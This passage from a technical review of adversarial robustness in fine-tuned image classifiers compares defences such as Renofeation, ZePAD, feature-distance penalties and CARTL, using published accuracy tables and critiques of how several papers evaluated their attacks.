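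θ₀ is the public network's weights, and f_l is the output of layer l. The penalty lets the new model benefit from pre-training without inheriting the weights.

Imitation can also pass on the weakness. Against models trained from random weights with this penalty alone, the attack still succeeded 31.8% of the time on average, compared with 74.3% against models with the same penalty that started from the public weights. The full method makes the imitation less exact by randomly dropping 10% of the features during training and averaging the weights over many steps. This lowered the success rate to 6.9%, close to the 5.5% for networks trained from random weights without imitation.

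The method kept most of the benefit of pre-training, with an average clean accuracy of 81.7%. On dogs, however, its clean accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 84.4% for the fine-tuned model with the same penalty. With only a third of the training images, the average gap between the two methods widened from 1.3 to 2.7 points. Models that started from random weights also needed 90,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuned ones.

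Chin and colleagues also tried adversarial training with three-step PGD while fine-tuning from the public weights. This lowered the attack's success rate from 74.3% to 54.7%, at about the same clean accuracy as Renofeation. Against this attacker, changing the starting weights protected the model better than adversarial training did. But Renofeation only makes attacks computed on the public network less effective. It doesn't train on adversarial examples, and Chin and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who has the downstream model's weights.

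### A defence that combines three encoders

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) keeps the public encoder and proposes Gen-AF, a more robust way of fine-tuning it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* criticises Gen-AF for reducing clean accuracy, which it says fell from 81.99% to 68.69% while robust accuracy rose from 35.58% to 62.28%. The clean accuracy comparison is doubtful because the 68.69% is for an ImageNet encoder on STL10, and the paper's own results give 66.14% for the undefended version of that encoder on the same task.

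The 2026 paper's own method, ZePAD, replaces the single public encoder with three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public encoders pre-trained with different methods, which the developer fine-tunes on adversarial examples. The fine-tuning loss is also lower when the distances between adversarial images' features are similar to those between the features of the clean originals. The developer trains the third encoder locally, on clean images only.

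The final answer is a weighted average of the three heads' probabilities. If a head gives its preferred class a probability of m, its weight is proportional to

$$m\, e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

A head with 90% confidence gets about six times the weight of one with 50% confidence. The local encoder is expected to be more confident on clean images, and the adversarially tuned encoders on altered images.

The paper promises downstream users four things:

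- no loss of clean accuracy
- resistance to adversarial examples computed on the public encoders
- no extra data or computation beyond ordinary fine-tuning
- a single round of adversarial tuning that serves many tasks

The main tests use AdvEncoder at 10/255. The table gives averages over encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with 11 methods. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images.

| Task | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
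|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | None | 82.63% | 52.03% |
| STL10 | ZePAD, tuned on STL10 | 82.51% | 73.13% |
| STL10 | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 | 84.86% | 73.19% |
| GTSRB | None | 79.18% | 17.22% |
| GTSRB | ZePAD, tuned on GTSRB | 94.51% | 74.93% |
| GTSRB | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 | 83.30% | 55.00% |
| SVHN | None | 66.41% | 13.11% |
| SVHN | ZePAD, tuned on SVHN | 94.59% | 86.97% |
| SVHN | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 | 77.12% | 59.47% |

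The claim about clean accuracy holds on average, but not for every encoder. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 3.83 points for one pre-training method. The large gains on GTSRB and SVHN are partly due to comparing three encoders with one, especially since one of the three was trained on local data.

Tuning once on CIFAR-10 protected models on other tasks too. It was enough for STL10, which has similar photos. On traffic signs and house numbers, the models were much more robust than undefended ones, but their robust accuracy was 20 to 28 points lower than with tuning on the task itself.

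Removing parts of the method shows which parts protect the model. The following results are for animal photos, with the attack computed on an encoder pre-trained with DINO.

| Encoders in the classifier | Adversarial tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked encoder alone | No | 85.01% | 35.46% |
| Two public and one local | No | 90.84% | 59.40% |
| Two public | Yes | 84.51% | 72.47% |
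| Two public and one local | Yes | 91.66% | 74.71% |

Adding two encoders that the attacker had not used raised robust accuracy by 24 points without adversarial training, and adversarial tuning added another 15 points. Much of the protection may therefore depend on the attacker not knowing which encoders the developer combined.

The paper tests this with an attack it calls white-box, in which the attacker knows both public encoders but not their tuned weights or the local encoder. By the usual definition, this is a transfer attack. Average robust accuracy was between 75% and 89% on five of the six datasets and 52.35% on the sixth, a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The tests cover five kinds of universal perturbation. They don't include attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, such as that of Zheng and colleagues, or attacks on the finished classifier that use its own weights.

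Larger perturbations weakened the defence. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged 79.46% over five encoders at 10/255 and 57.75% at 16/255.

The method does not save computation for a single task, because the developer must adversarially tune two encoders and train a third. According to the paper, it requires less computation than separate adversarial training once there are more tasks than encoders. The finished classifier also takes about 30% longer to process an image, and its memory use rises from 67 to 157 megabytes.

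## Ordinary fine-tuning of an ordinary pre-trained network

Most downstream models have had no adversarial training, and white-box attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 defeat them completely. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) tested three vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 87% and 96% on clean images, and 0.00% under each of PGD with 20 or 100 steps, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

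When every model scores zero, researchers can't tell whether pre-training or the method of fine-tuning affects robustness, so they use much smaller perturbation budgets.

### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a fine-tuned model is less robust than one trained from random weights for the same task. They used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on six photo datasets and on Alphabet, a dataset they made by shifting the 26 letters and adding noise. For each dataset, they trained one model from scratch, one by adding a new head to a frozen ImageNet encoder, and one by fine-tuning all the pre-trained weights.

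The models differed in clean accuracy, so the researchers also calculated what share of it each one lost under attack. They call this the decline ratio:

$$DR = \frac{A_{clean} - A_{adv}}{A_{clean}}$$

On Pets, a set of cat and dog photos, the model trained from scratch fell from 60.62% to 40.23%, a relative decline of 34%. The fully fine-tuned model fell from 89.78% to 15.70%, a relative decline of 83%.

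The attack was 10-step PGD with a budget of 0.5. This budget must be on the 0–255 pixel scale, because the paper also uses a budget of 2.0, which would exceed the full range on a 0–1 scale. A budget of 0.5/255 is half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Dataset | From scratch | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% → 40.23% | 86.45% → 3.38% | 89.78% → 15.70% |
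| NICO (animals and vehicles) | 81.29% → 53.45% | 91.03% → 10.34% | 94.27% → 28.33% |
| Flowers | 61.29% → 55.96% | 87.98% → 8.23% | 91.98% → 27.86% |
| Cars | 74.54% → 53.61% | 41.90% → 0.12% | 81.25% → 18.57% |
| Food | 74.52% → 28.24% | 58.59% → 0.74% | 78.93% → 22.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% → 57.33% | 78.48% → 0.00% | 95.54% → 1.34% |
| Alphabet | 100.00% → 99.92% | 59.60% → 0.00% | 99.94% → 2.90% |

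Full fine-tuning gave the best clean accuracy on all six photo datasets, but the models trained from scratch were more robust to attack on all of them. On CIFAR-10, pre-training raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 56 points. Freezing the encoder gave the least robust model on every dataset. Freezing can have the opposite effect when the encoder was adversarially trained, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

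The size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5:

| Dataset | From scratch, PGD | From scratch, AutoAttack | Full fine-tuning, PGD | Full fine-tuning, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 40.23% | 5.61% | 15.70% | 1.04% |
| NICO | 53.45% | 13.06% | 28.33% | 5.57% |
| Flowers | 55.96% | 3.48% | 27.86% | 11.35% |
| Cars | 53.61% | 3.46% | 18.57% | 2.46% |
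| Food | 28.24% | 2.45% | 22.30% | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.33% | 18.61% | 1.34% | 0.41% |
| Alphabet | 99.92% | 99.69% | 2.90% | 0.00% |

Averaged over the six photo datasets, the robustness advantage of training from scratch falls from 29 points under PGD to about 4 under AutoAttack. On Flowers, the fine-tuned model was more robust than the one trained from scratch, although the paper describes fine-tuned models as less robust by every measure.

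PGD was probably too weak here. Each of its ten steps covered an eighth of the budget, so a pixel that took two or more steps in the wrong direction ended short of the limit. On five of the seven datasets, single-step FGSM, which always moves the full distance, did slightly more damage than PGD to the models trained from scratch. Those models may also have been extremely confident, which Croce and Hein found can leave PGD without a usable gradient.

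The PGD results therefore exaggerate how much pre-training reduces robustness on photos. The reduction is clearest on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, which have enough images to train a good model from scratch.

### Where the weakness comes from

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to non-robust features. These are patterns that help a model predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can erase or reverse. They argue that a fine-tuned model inherits many of them from the ImageNet network.

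A simple model, which Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, adapt from earlier work, shows how such features can be both useful and fragile. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the features and takes the sign is correct with probability

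$$\Phi\big(\eta\sqrt{d}\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 features and η = 0.0233, each feature alone is nearly useless, but the classifier is 99% accurate. An attacker who shifts every feature by 2η, less than 5% of its standard deviation, reverses all the means and reduces accuracy to 1%.

Li and colleagues also use the model to argue that full fine-tuning makes a classifier rely on more weak features, each less predictive. The mathematics does not support this, because full fine-tuning in their setup doubles every weight, which doesn't change the sign of the average or any of the classifier's answers. Evidence for an effect of fine-tuning therefore has to come from experiments.

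Zhang and colleagues looked for inherited features by using universal perturbations, which are patterns that make a model give a chosen answer. On Alphabet, the pattern for the model trained from scratch contained visible parts of the target letter. The pattern for the fine-tuned model looked like noise, yet the model classified the pattern alone as an "A" with 100% confidence. The finished model's pattern also worked on versions of the model from the first batches of fine-tuning, before it could have learned much from the letters.

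They also computed universal perturbations on the ImageNet network itself. These clearly lowered the accuracy of models fine-tuned from it but hardly affected models trained from scratch. The decline ratio tended to be larger when the new images differed more from ImageNet, as measured by a statistical distance between the features of the two sets of images.

This is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit particular weaknesses, and it agrees with the transfer attacks on public encoders, but it does not show that they have more weaknesses overall than models trained from scratch. A model trained from scratch can have non-robust features of its own that a pattern computed on another network would not exploit, and the AutoAttack results suggest that the photo models had many of them.

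### Seven ways to fine-tune

Zhang and colleagues tested finished models, while Li and colleagues tracked robustness throughout fine-tuning. Li's group made about 2,100 measurements under attack on 231 models. They started from ViT-Base, a vision transformer with ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in 21,843 classes, and compared seven fine-tuning methods that differ in which weights they train.

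| Method | What it trains besides the head | Share of weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 100% |
| Linear probing | Nothing | 0.01% |
| BitFit | The bias terms, which are constants added inside each layer | 0.13% |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the attention weights | 1.19% |
| Adapter | Small new layers inserted into the network | 2.03% |
| Compacter | Adapters built from products of even smaller matrices | 0.07% |
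| (IA)³ | Factors that scale the outputs of some layers up or down | 0.07% |

The shares come from an early version of the paper. The published version gives a range of 0.07% to 3.97% for the methods between linear probing and full fine-tuning.

LoRA illustrates how a method can change a layer while training few weights. For an input x, the layer computes

$$W_0x + \Delta W x, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

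LoRA keeps the pre-trained matrix W₀ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change ΔW. In ViT-Base, an attention matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, LoRA trains only 12,288 numbers. ΔW still affects the whole layer, so the layer's output may not stay close to the original even though few numbers are trained.

The researchers attacked the models with 15-step PGD at a budget of 1/255, every 50 training steps at first and less often after step 700. They ran these tests on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256 (general photos), CUB200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). The last two require fine distinctions between classes.

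### How robust accuracy rises and falls

Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Caltech256 using BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning. Across the four methods, robust accuracy rose to about 25% around training step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Clean accuracy kept improving and reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and Adapter. On the other datasets, robustness also peaked within the first three passes through the training data.

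Some of the early rise in robust accuracy is unavoidable, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and a new head with random weights and 256 classes gets less than 1% of clean images right. This doesn't explain the later decline, when clean accuracy was rising while robust accuracy fell.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model first uses pre-trained features, then learns non-robust features from the new dataset to gain the last few points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give nearly the opposite account, tracing the non-robust features to pre-training. Each account has some support. A decline in robustness that begins hundreds of steps into training suggests that fine-tuning itself does damage. But Zhang and colleagues' frozen encoders could not learn new features, yet they produced the least robust models.

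The two explanations are compatible, because a model can inherit fragile features and then give them more weight, or add others, as it fits the new labels. Neither study measured how the model's use of individual features changed during training. Li and colleagues propose tracking robustness on both the old and the new images, which would help separate inherited fragility from fragility acquired during fine-tuning.

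A developer could stop fine-tuning when robustness peaks, but would give up clean accuracy for robustness to perturbations of only 1/255. The peak may also be lower than it looks, because the researchers measured it only with PGD. They cite evidence that PGD is reliable for undefended models, but AutoAttack often gave much lower robustness figures than PGD for the ResNet-18 models.

### Simple and complex tasks

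To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted each model's clean and robust accuracy at every measurement. They then calculated the area under the Pareto frontier, which consists of the points that no other point exceeded on both measures. A larger area means better trade-offs between the two.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | LoRA | Adapter | Compacter | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
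| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Caltech256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CUB200 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit did best on the two simpler tasks, with areas 81.5% above the average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100, although the paper's text swaps these two percentages. Compacter did best on the three more complex tasks, with areas above the average by 24% on Caltech256, 34.6% on CUB200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. Li and colleagues conclude that changing only the edges of a network suits simple tasks, while complex tasks benefit from changes in or around the attention layers.

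The table gives only weak support for this rule. BitFit was 0.01 behind Compacter on each of the complex tasks. LoRA and Adapter also work in or around the attention layers, and both were below average on Caltech256. BitFit is an odd example of a change at the edges, since it alters biases throughout the network. It is safer to conclude that BitFit did well on every task and that linear probing and full fine-tuning were usually below average.

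The number of trained weights does not explain the ranking either. Compacter and (IA)³ trained the same small share of the weights but differed noticeably on Stanford Dogs. When the researchers varied the size of LoRA's matrices, the size of the adapters and the layers they changed, the finished models all had low robust accuracy, with no consistent pattern.

The area under the frontier also favours methods whose robustness peaks high, even if it later disappears. The area cannot exceed the highest robust accuracy on the frontier, so BitFit's 0.33 on Caltech256 implies a peak of at least 33%, well above the roughly 25% for the group. Li and colleagues note that BitFit's robustness peaks higher but falls faster. The area may therefore be a poor guide for a developer who trains until clean accuracy stops improving.

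Robustness fell more steeply on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly stable over the last two points of clean accuracy gained. On Caltech256, CUB200 and Stanford Dogs, it dropped sharply over the last ten points. Li and colleagues think that telling similar birds or dogs apart forces a model to use finer and more fragile details. Despite the gentler decline, overall robustness was no higher on CIFAR-10 than on Caltech256. The best area on CIFAR-10 was 0.21, which every method matched or exceeded on Caltech256.

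In another test on Places365, with about 1.8 million images, clean accuracy was around 50% and robust accuracy was below 5%, too low to show a trend.

Li and colleagues used the sixth dataset in the main study, DomainNet, to test how models handle unfamiliar styles of image rather than attacks. DomainNet shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photos, sketches and clip art. They fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles rose and then levelled off, without the sharp decline seen under attack, so a model that copes well with unfamiliar images can still be easy to attack. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%.

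### When an undefended model looks robust

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, report much higher robustness. They fine-tuned ordinary ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 on four datasets and attacked them with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. Across all budgets, the ResNet-50's lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 23.20%. They recommend choosing a pre-trained network partly by such figures.

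If the budget applies to each pixel on the 0–1 scale, this result cannot be the model's true robust accuracy, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for only one tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%, and PGD must have missed a successful attack on at least 13% of the images.

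The paper does not state the pixel scale, the norm or the number of PGD steps, so 0.5 could mean a smaller change. But other results also point to a faulty evaluation. Each accuracy under attack in the table is the lowest across all budgets, except in the last row, which gives the highest.

| Model and dataset | What a sound test should find | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | PGD well below FGSM | PGD 23.20%, FGSM 23.02% |
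| MobileNet, MNIST | PGD below FGSM | PGD 69.62%, FGSM 10.22% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD far below random noise | PGD 17.60%, noise 17.24% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Weakest noise close to the clean 92.44% | Noise 51.15% |

PGD can do everything FGSM can and then improve on it, so it should do at least as much damage. On MNIST, however, the MobileNet's accuracy was 59 points higher under PGD than under FGSM. A common cause of such a result is a step size that stays fixed while the budget grows. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255, or about 0.08, even if the budget is 0.5. The paper gives too little detail to tell whether this happened.

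The noise results suggest a separate fault. Random noise of 0.001 on the 0–1 scale is invisible and should barely change accuracy, yet the ResNet-50 never exceeded 51.15% under noise. Its best accuracies under FGSM and PGD were similar, at 48.22% and 49.39%. Something common to all three tests may have lowered accuracy before any attack began, such as a mistake in how the program rescaled the images. If the budget was in a smaller unit, the noise was even weaker and the low accuracy is harder to explain. On both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the DenseNet results for noise and FGSM are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that the results were miscopied or that the same attack ran twice.

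A few tests that need little compute could locate the faults. The first is to run the whole procedure with a budget of zero, which should reproduce the clean accuracy of 92.44%. If it gives about 50%, the problem is in how the images are prepared.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend several further checks:

- Plot accuracy against the budget. It should never rise as the budget grows, and it should eventually reach the level of random guessing.
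- Double the number of PGD steps. If accuracy falls, the original attack had not finished its search.
- Start PGD from at least ten random points, in case the gradient near the original image is misleading.
- Compare PGD with random noise, transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients. If any of these succeeds on many images where PGD fails, PGD needs improvement and the model may be masking its gradients.

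They also advise counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as AutoAttack does. If the ResNet-50 still scored 23% at 8/255 after all these checks, real robustness would be a plausible explanation. The three undefended transformers that Wang and colleagues tested at that budget scored zero.

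## Ordinary fine-tuning of an adversarially trained network

A developer who wants a robust model without running adversarial training could download an adversarially trained network and fine-tune it on ordinary images. Shafahi and colleagues ran the main experiments on this method. Their fine-tuned models kept part of the original robustness when the encoder stayed frozen, but almost none when fine-tuning updated all the weights.

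### Retraining a robust network block by block

Shafahi and colleagues first looked for the layers that make a network robust. They divided two adversarially trained Wide ResNets, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, into 17 blocks each. They gave the last few blocks new random weights, trained only those blocks on clean images from the same dataset, and attacked the resulting network with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They repeated the procedure with more and more blocks.

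Retraining only the last blocks did not reduce robust accuracy. When the researchers replaced just the final normalisation and linear layers, it even rose slightly above the original 45.84% on CIFAR-10 and 22.76% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that a network's robustness comes mainly from its features, which a new head can reuse.

The retrained blocks started from random weights, so replacing all 17 is the same as ordinary training from scratch. The experiment is good evidence of where the robustness lies, but it does not measure how quickly fine-tuning removes robustness from pre-trained weights. The labels and images also stayed the same throughout.

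### A new task with a frozen encoder

Next, Shafahi and colleagues changed the task. They froze the encoder and trained a new linear head on clean images. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained encoders, again at 8/255.

| Pre-training data | New task | Clean accuracy, ordinary encoder | Clean accuracy, robust encoder | Robust accuracy, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
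| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.66% | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The same half | 80.20% | 64.96% | 25.16% |

Every model with an ordinary encoder had 0.00% robust accuracy, so the robust encoders transferred some robustness. However, models with robust encoders had clean accuracy 8 to 15 points lower than those with ordinary encoders.

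Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy, compared with 72.05% and 17.70% for transfer from CIFAR-100. A developer with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and enough computing power would therefore have no reason to choose the transferred model.

Shafahi and colleagues use the split dataset to make a more favourable comparison. They average the results for the two halves of CIFAR-100, which gives 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, and say that this matches adversarial training on all 100 classes (59.87% and 22.76%). But choosing among 100 labels is harder than choosing among the 50 in each half, so the comparison makes the transferred models look better than they would on an equal task.

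### Starting from ImageNet

ImageNet networks are a more common starting point in practice. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 5/255. It reached 59.05% clean accuracy and about 27% accuracy under 20-step PGD. They then enlarged the CIFAR images to ImageNet size and trained new heads on the frozen encoder. The attacks used the same budget.

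| New task | Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 68.88% | 15.21% | 18.34% |

The robust encoder now lowered clean accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. Robust accuracy was still about half of the 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100 that adversarial training on the new task achieved with the same architecture.

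The paper says that the CIFAR-10 model kept most of the ImageNet network's 27% accuracy under attack. That comparison ignores how much easier CIFAR-10's ten-class task is. Under attack, the ImageNet network kept about 46% of its clean accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 model kept 26%.

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared adversarial training from scratch, adversarial fine-tuning of the robust ImageNet network, and training a new head on the frozen robust encoder. The frozen encoder had the best clean accuracy at every data size. It also had the best robust accuracy with very few images per class, but adversarial fine-tuning became more robust with more images. Training the head on clean images was about three times as fast as adversarial fine-tuning, because adversarial fine-tuning needed three PGD steps for each batch.

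### A false gain from extra layers

A linear head on the robust ImageNet encoder could fit only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images. Shafahi and colleagues added up to five hidden layers of 2,048 units before the linear head, hoping to improve clean accuracy. One hidden layer was enough to fit all the training images, but accuracy on new images did not improve.

Robust accuracy under PGD, however, rose with each layer. It rose even on an ordinary encoder, which had no robustness to pass on:

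| Hidden layers on the ordinary encoder | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% |
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.31% |
| 5 | 6.61% |

The researchers suspected vanishing gradients, the problem that Croce and Hein later found in published defences. A network that fits its training data perfectly can make predictions so confident that the cross-entropy loss is almost flat.

A second attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares raw scores directly and does not flatten out when the network is overconfident. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 0.00% on the ordinary encoder but held up on the robust encoder as the number of hidden layers grew, so its robustness was not an artefact of the PGD loss. Anyone who compares heads of different depths with PGD alone could mistake overconfidence for inherited robustness.

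### A penalty for moving the features

Freezing the encoder limits how well a model can adapt, so Shafahi and colleagues also trained all the weights. To protect the robust features, they adapted learning without forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. The original method keeps the network's answers close to the old ones. Theirs keeps the features close:

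$$\min_{\theta_g,\,\theta_h}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(h(g(x;\theta_g)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\big\| g(x;\theta_g) - g(x;\theta_r)\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here θ_r is the encoder's original robust weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The images x are clean images from the new task, so training involves no attacks. The researchers trained only the head for the first half of the 20,000 steps, then the head and the encoder together.

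They computed the old features once and stored them, so they trained without the usual random crops and flips, which moved the robust encoder's features by about 5.5 on average. A shift of that size would add 0.55 to the loss at λ = 0.1, about 0.03 at λ = 0.005, and practically nothing at λ = 0.0000001.

The table gives the results for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

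| Training | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| All weights | 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| All weights | 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| All weights | 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| All weights | 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% |
| All weights | 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Head only | – | 72.05% | 17.70% |

The first row is close to ordinary full fine-tuning. The network started from robust weights but ended with almost no robustness, even though nothing in the training penalized robustness. Clean accuracy was 17 points higher than with the frozen encoder.

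At a penalty of λ = 0.005, the model was as robust as with a frozen encoder and 7.3 points more accurate on clean images, although the comparison is not exact because the frozen model was trained with crops and flips. Below that value, robustness drops quickly. Lowering λ from 0.0025 to 0.001 raises clean accuracy by about 4 points but reduces robust accuracy by 11. Above 0.005, clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy hardly rises. No setting came near the 45.84% robust accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

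The penalty's protection is also indirect. How far an attack moves the new features has an upper limit, by the triangle inequality:

$$\|g(x+\delta;\theta_g)-g(x;\theta_g)\| \le \|g(x+\delta;\theta_g)-g(x+\delta;\theta_r)\| + \|g(x+\delta;\theta_r)-g(x;\theta_r)\| + \|g(x;\theta_r)-g(x;\theta_g)\|$$

Adversarial pre-training keeps the second term small, at least for images like those in the pre-training data, and the penalty keeps the third small. Neither limits the first term, the difference between the new and old encoders on attacked images. In these experiments, that term presumably stayed small because fine-tuning started from the robust weights and did not move far from them.

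*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) supports this reading with evidence from a different kind of model, CLIP, which matches images with text. The paper tries to transfer robustness by training one model to imitate another, but imitation on clean images alone did not produce reliable robustness. Imitating a robust network's features on clean images is therefore probably not enough unless the imitator is already robust.

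Shafahi and colleagues also used the penalty when fine-tuning the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images, so the task did not change. With λ = 0.00005, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71%. Robustness barely changed, with accuracy rising from 22.76% to 23.44% under PGD and falling from 23.16% to 22.94% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Even at λ = 0.00001, the network kept 21.83% under PGD, whereas a penalty a hundred times as strong had preserved only 4.70% in the transfer to CIFAR-10. Clean training alone therefore does not destroy robustness quickly. The damage seems to come from reshaping the features for a new task, and little reshaping was needed here because the network already fitted the images and labels.

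*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) pursues the same aim by fine-tuning only one module of an adversarially trained network on clean data. It estimates how much the adversarial loss could rise if each module's weights changed by a limited amount, then chooses the module with the smallest estimated rise.

### CARTL and the retraining of more layers

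There are many intermediate choices between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning the whole network. *CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned the last k blocks of a robust network on a new task and froze the earlier ones. It transferred one Wide ResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and a smaller one from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, and tested them with 100-step PGD at 8/255.

Clean accuracy rose steadily as the researchers fine-tuned more blocks. Robust accuracy rose at first, then fell quickly, and ended close to zero. They attribute the early rise to the improvement in clean accuracy. Li and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in ordinary networks over the course of training.

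CARTL tries to postpone the fall with one change to pre-training and one to fine-tuning. During adversarial pre-training, it adds a penalty on the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its attacked version x̃:

$$L_{AT} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\sum \big\| f^{(L-k)}(x) - f^{(L-k)}(\tilde{x}) \big\|_2$$

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, f^(L−k) is the output of the layers that will later stay frozen, and d is the number of features. This penalty acts directly on the effect of an attack, unlike the penalty of Shafahi and colleagues.

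The second change limits how much the retrained layers can amplify whatever difference remains. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constants of successive layers multiply. If three layers each have a constant of 2, a feature shift of 1 can grow to 8. With constants of 0.4, it shrinks to 0.064 at most. CARTL enforces such a limit during fine-tuning by rescaling each retrained weight matrix:

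$$W_{*} = \beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

Here σ(W) is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, and β is a number up to 1. The limit can help because it applies during training, where it keeps the network from separating classes by magnifying small feature differences, which are the easiest for an attacker to reverse. Shrinking the weights after training would achieve little, because the gaps between the class scores would shrink too.

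The table shows what each change contributed in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Blocks retrained | Plain fine-tuning | With limited amplification | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.22%, 25.23% | 83.72%, 26.29% | 85.51%, 28.47% |
| 6 | 86.92%, 25.38% | 86.87%, 27.95% | 87.79%, 30.94% |
| 8 | 90.82%, 18.54% | 90.92%, 29.97% | 91.30%, 29.34% |

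The limit on amplification matters most when fine-tuning changes many blocks. With eight blocks, it added 11 points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. The feature penalty helped with four or six blocks but made almost no difference with eight, where fewer layers remained frozen.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of about 28% over the baseline. That figure compares CARTL with the method of Shafahi and colleagues at about 90% clean accuracy, where the older method has almost no robustness left. CARTL's gain over plain fine-tuning of the same eight blocks is about 11 points.

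Chen, Hu and colleagues also re-tested the older penalty with their own network and the stronger attack:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 89.87% | 0.22% |
| 0.005 | 84.86% | 8.59% |
| 0.01 | 81.45% | 16.67% |
| 0.1 | 74.87% | 17.59% |

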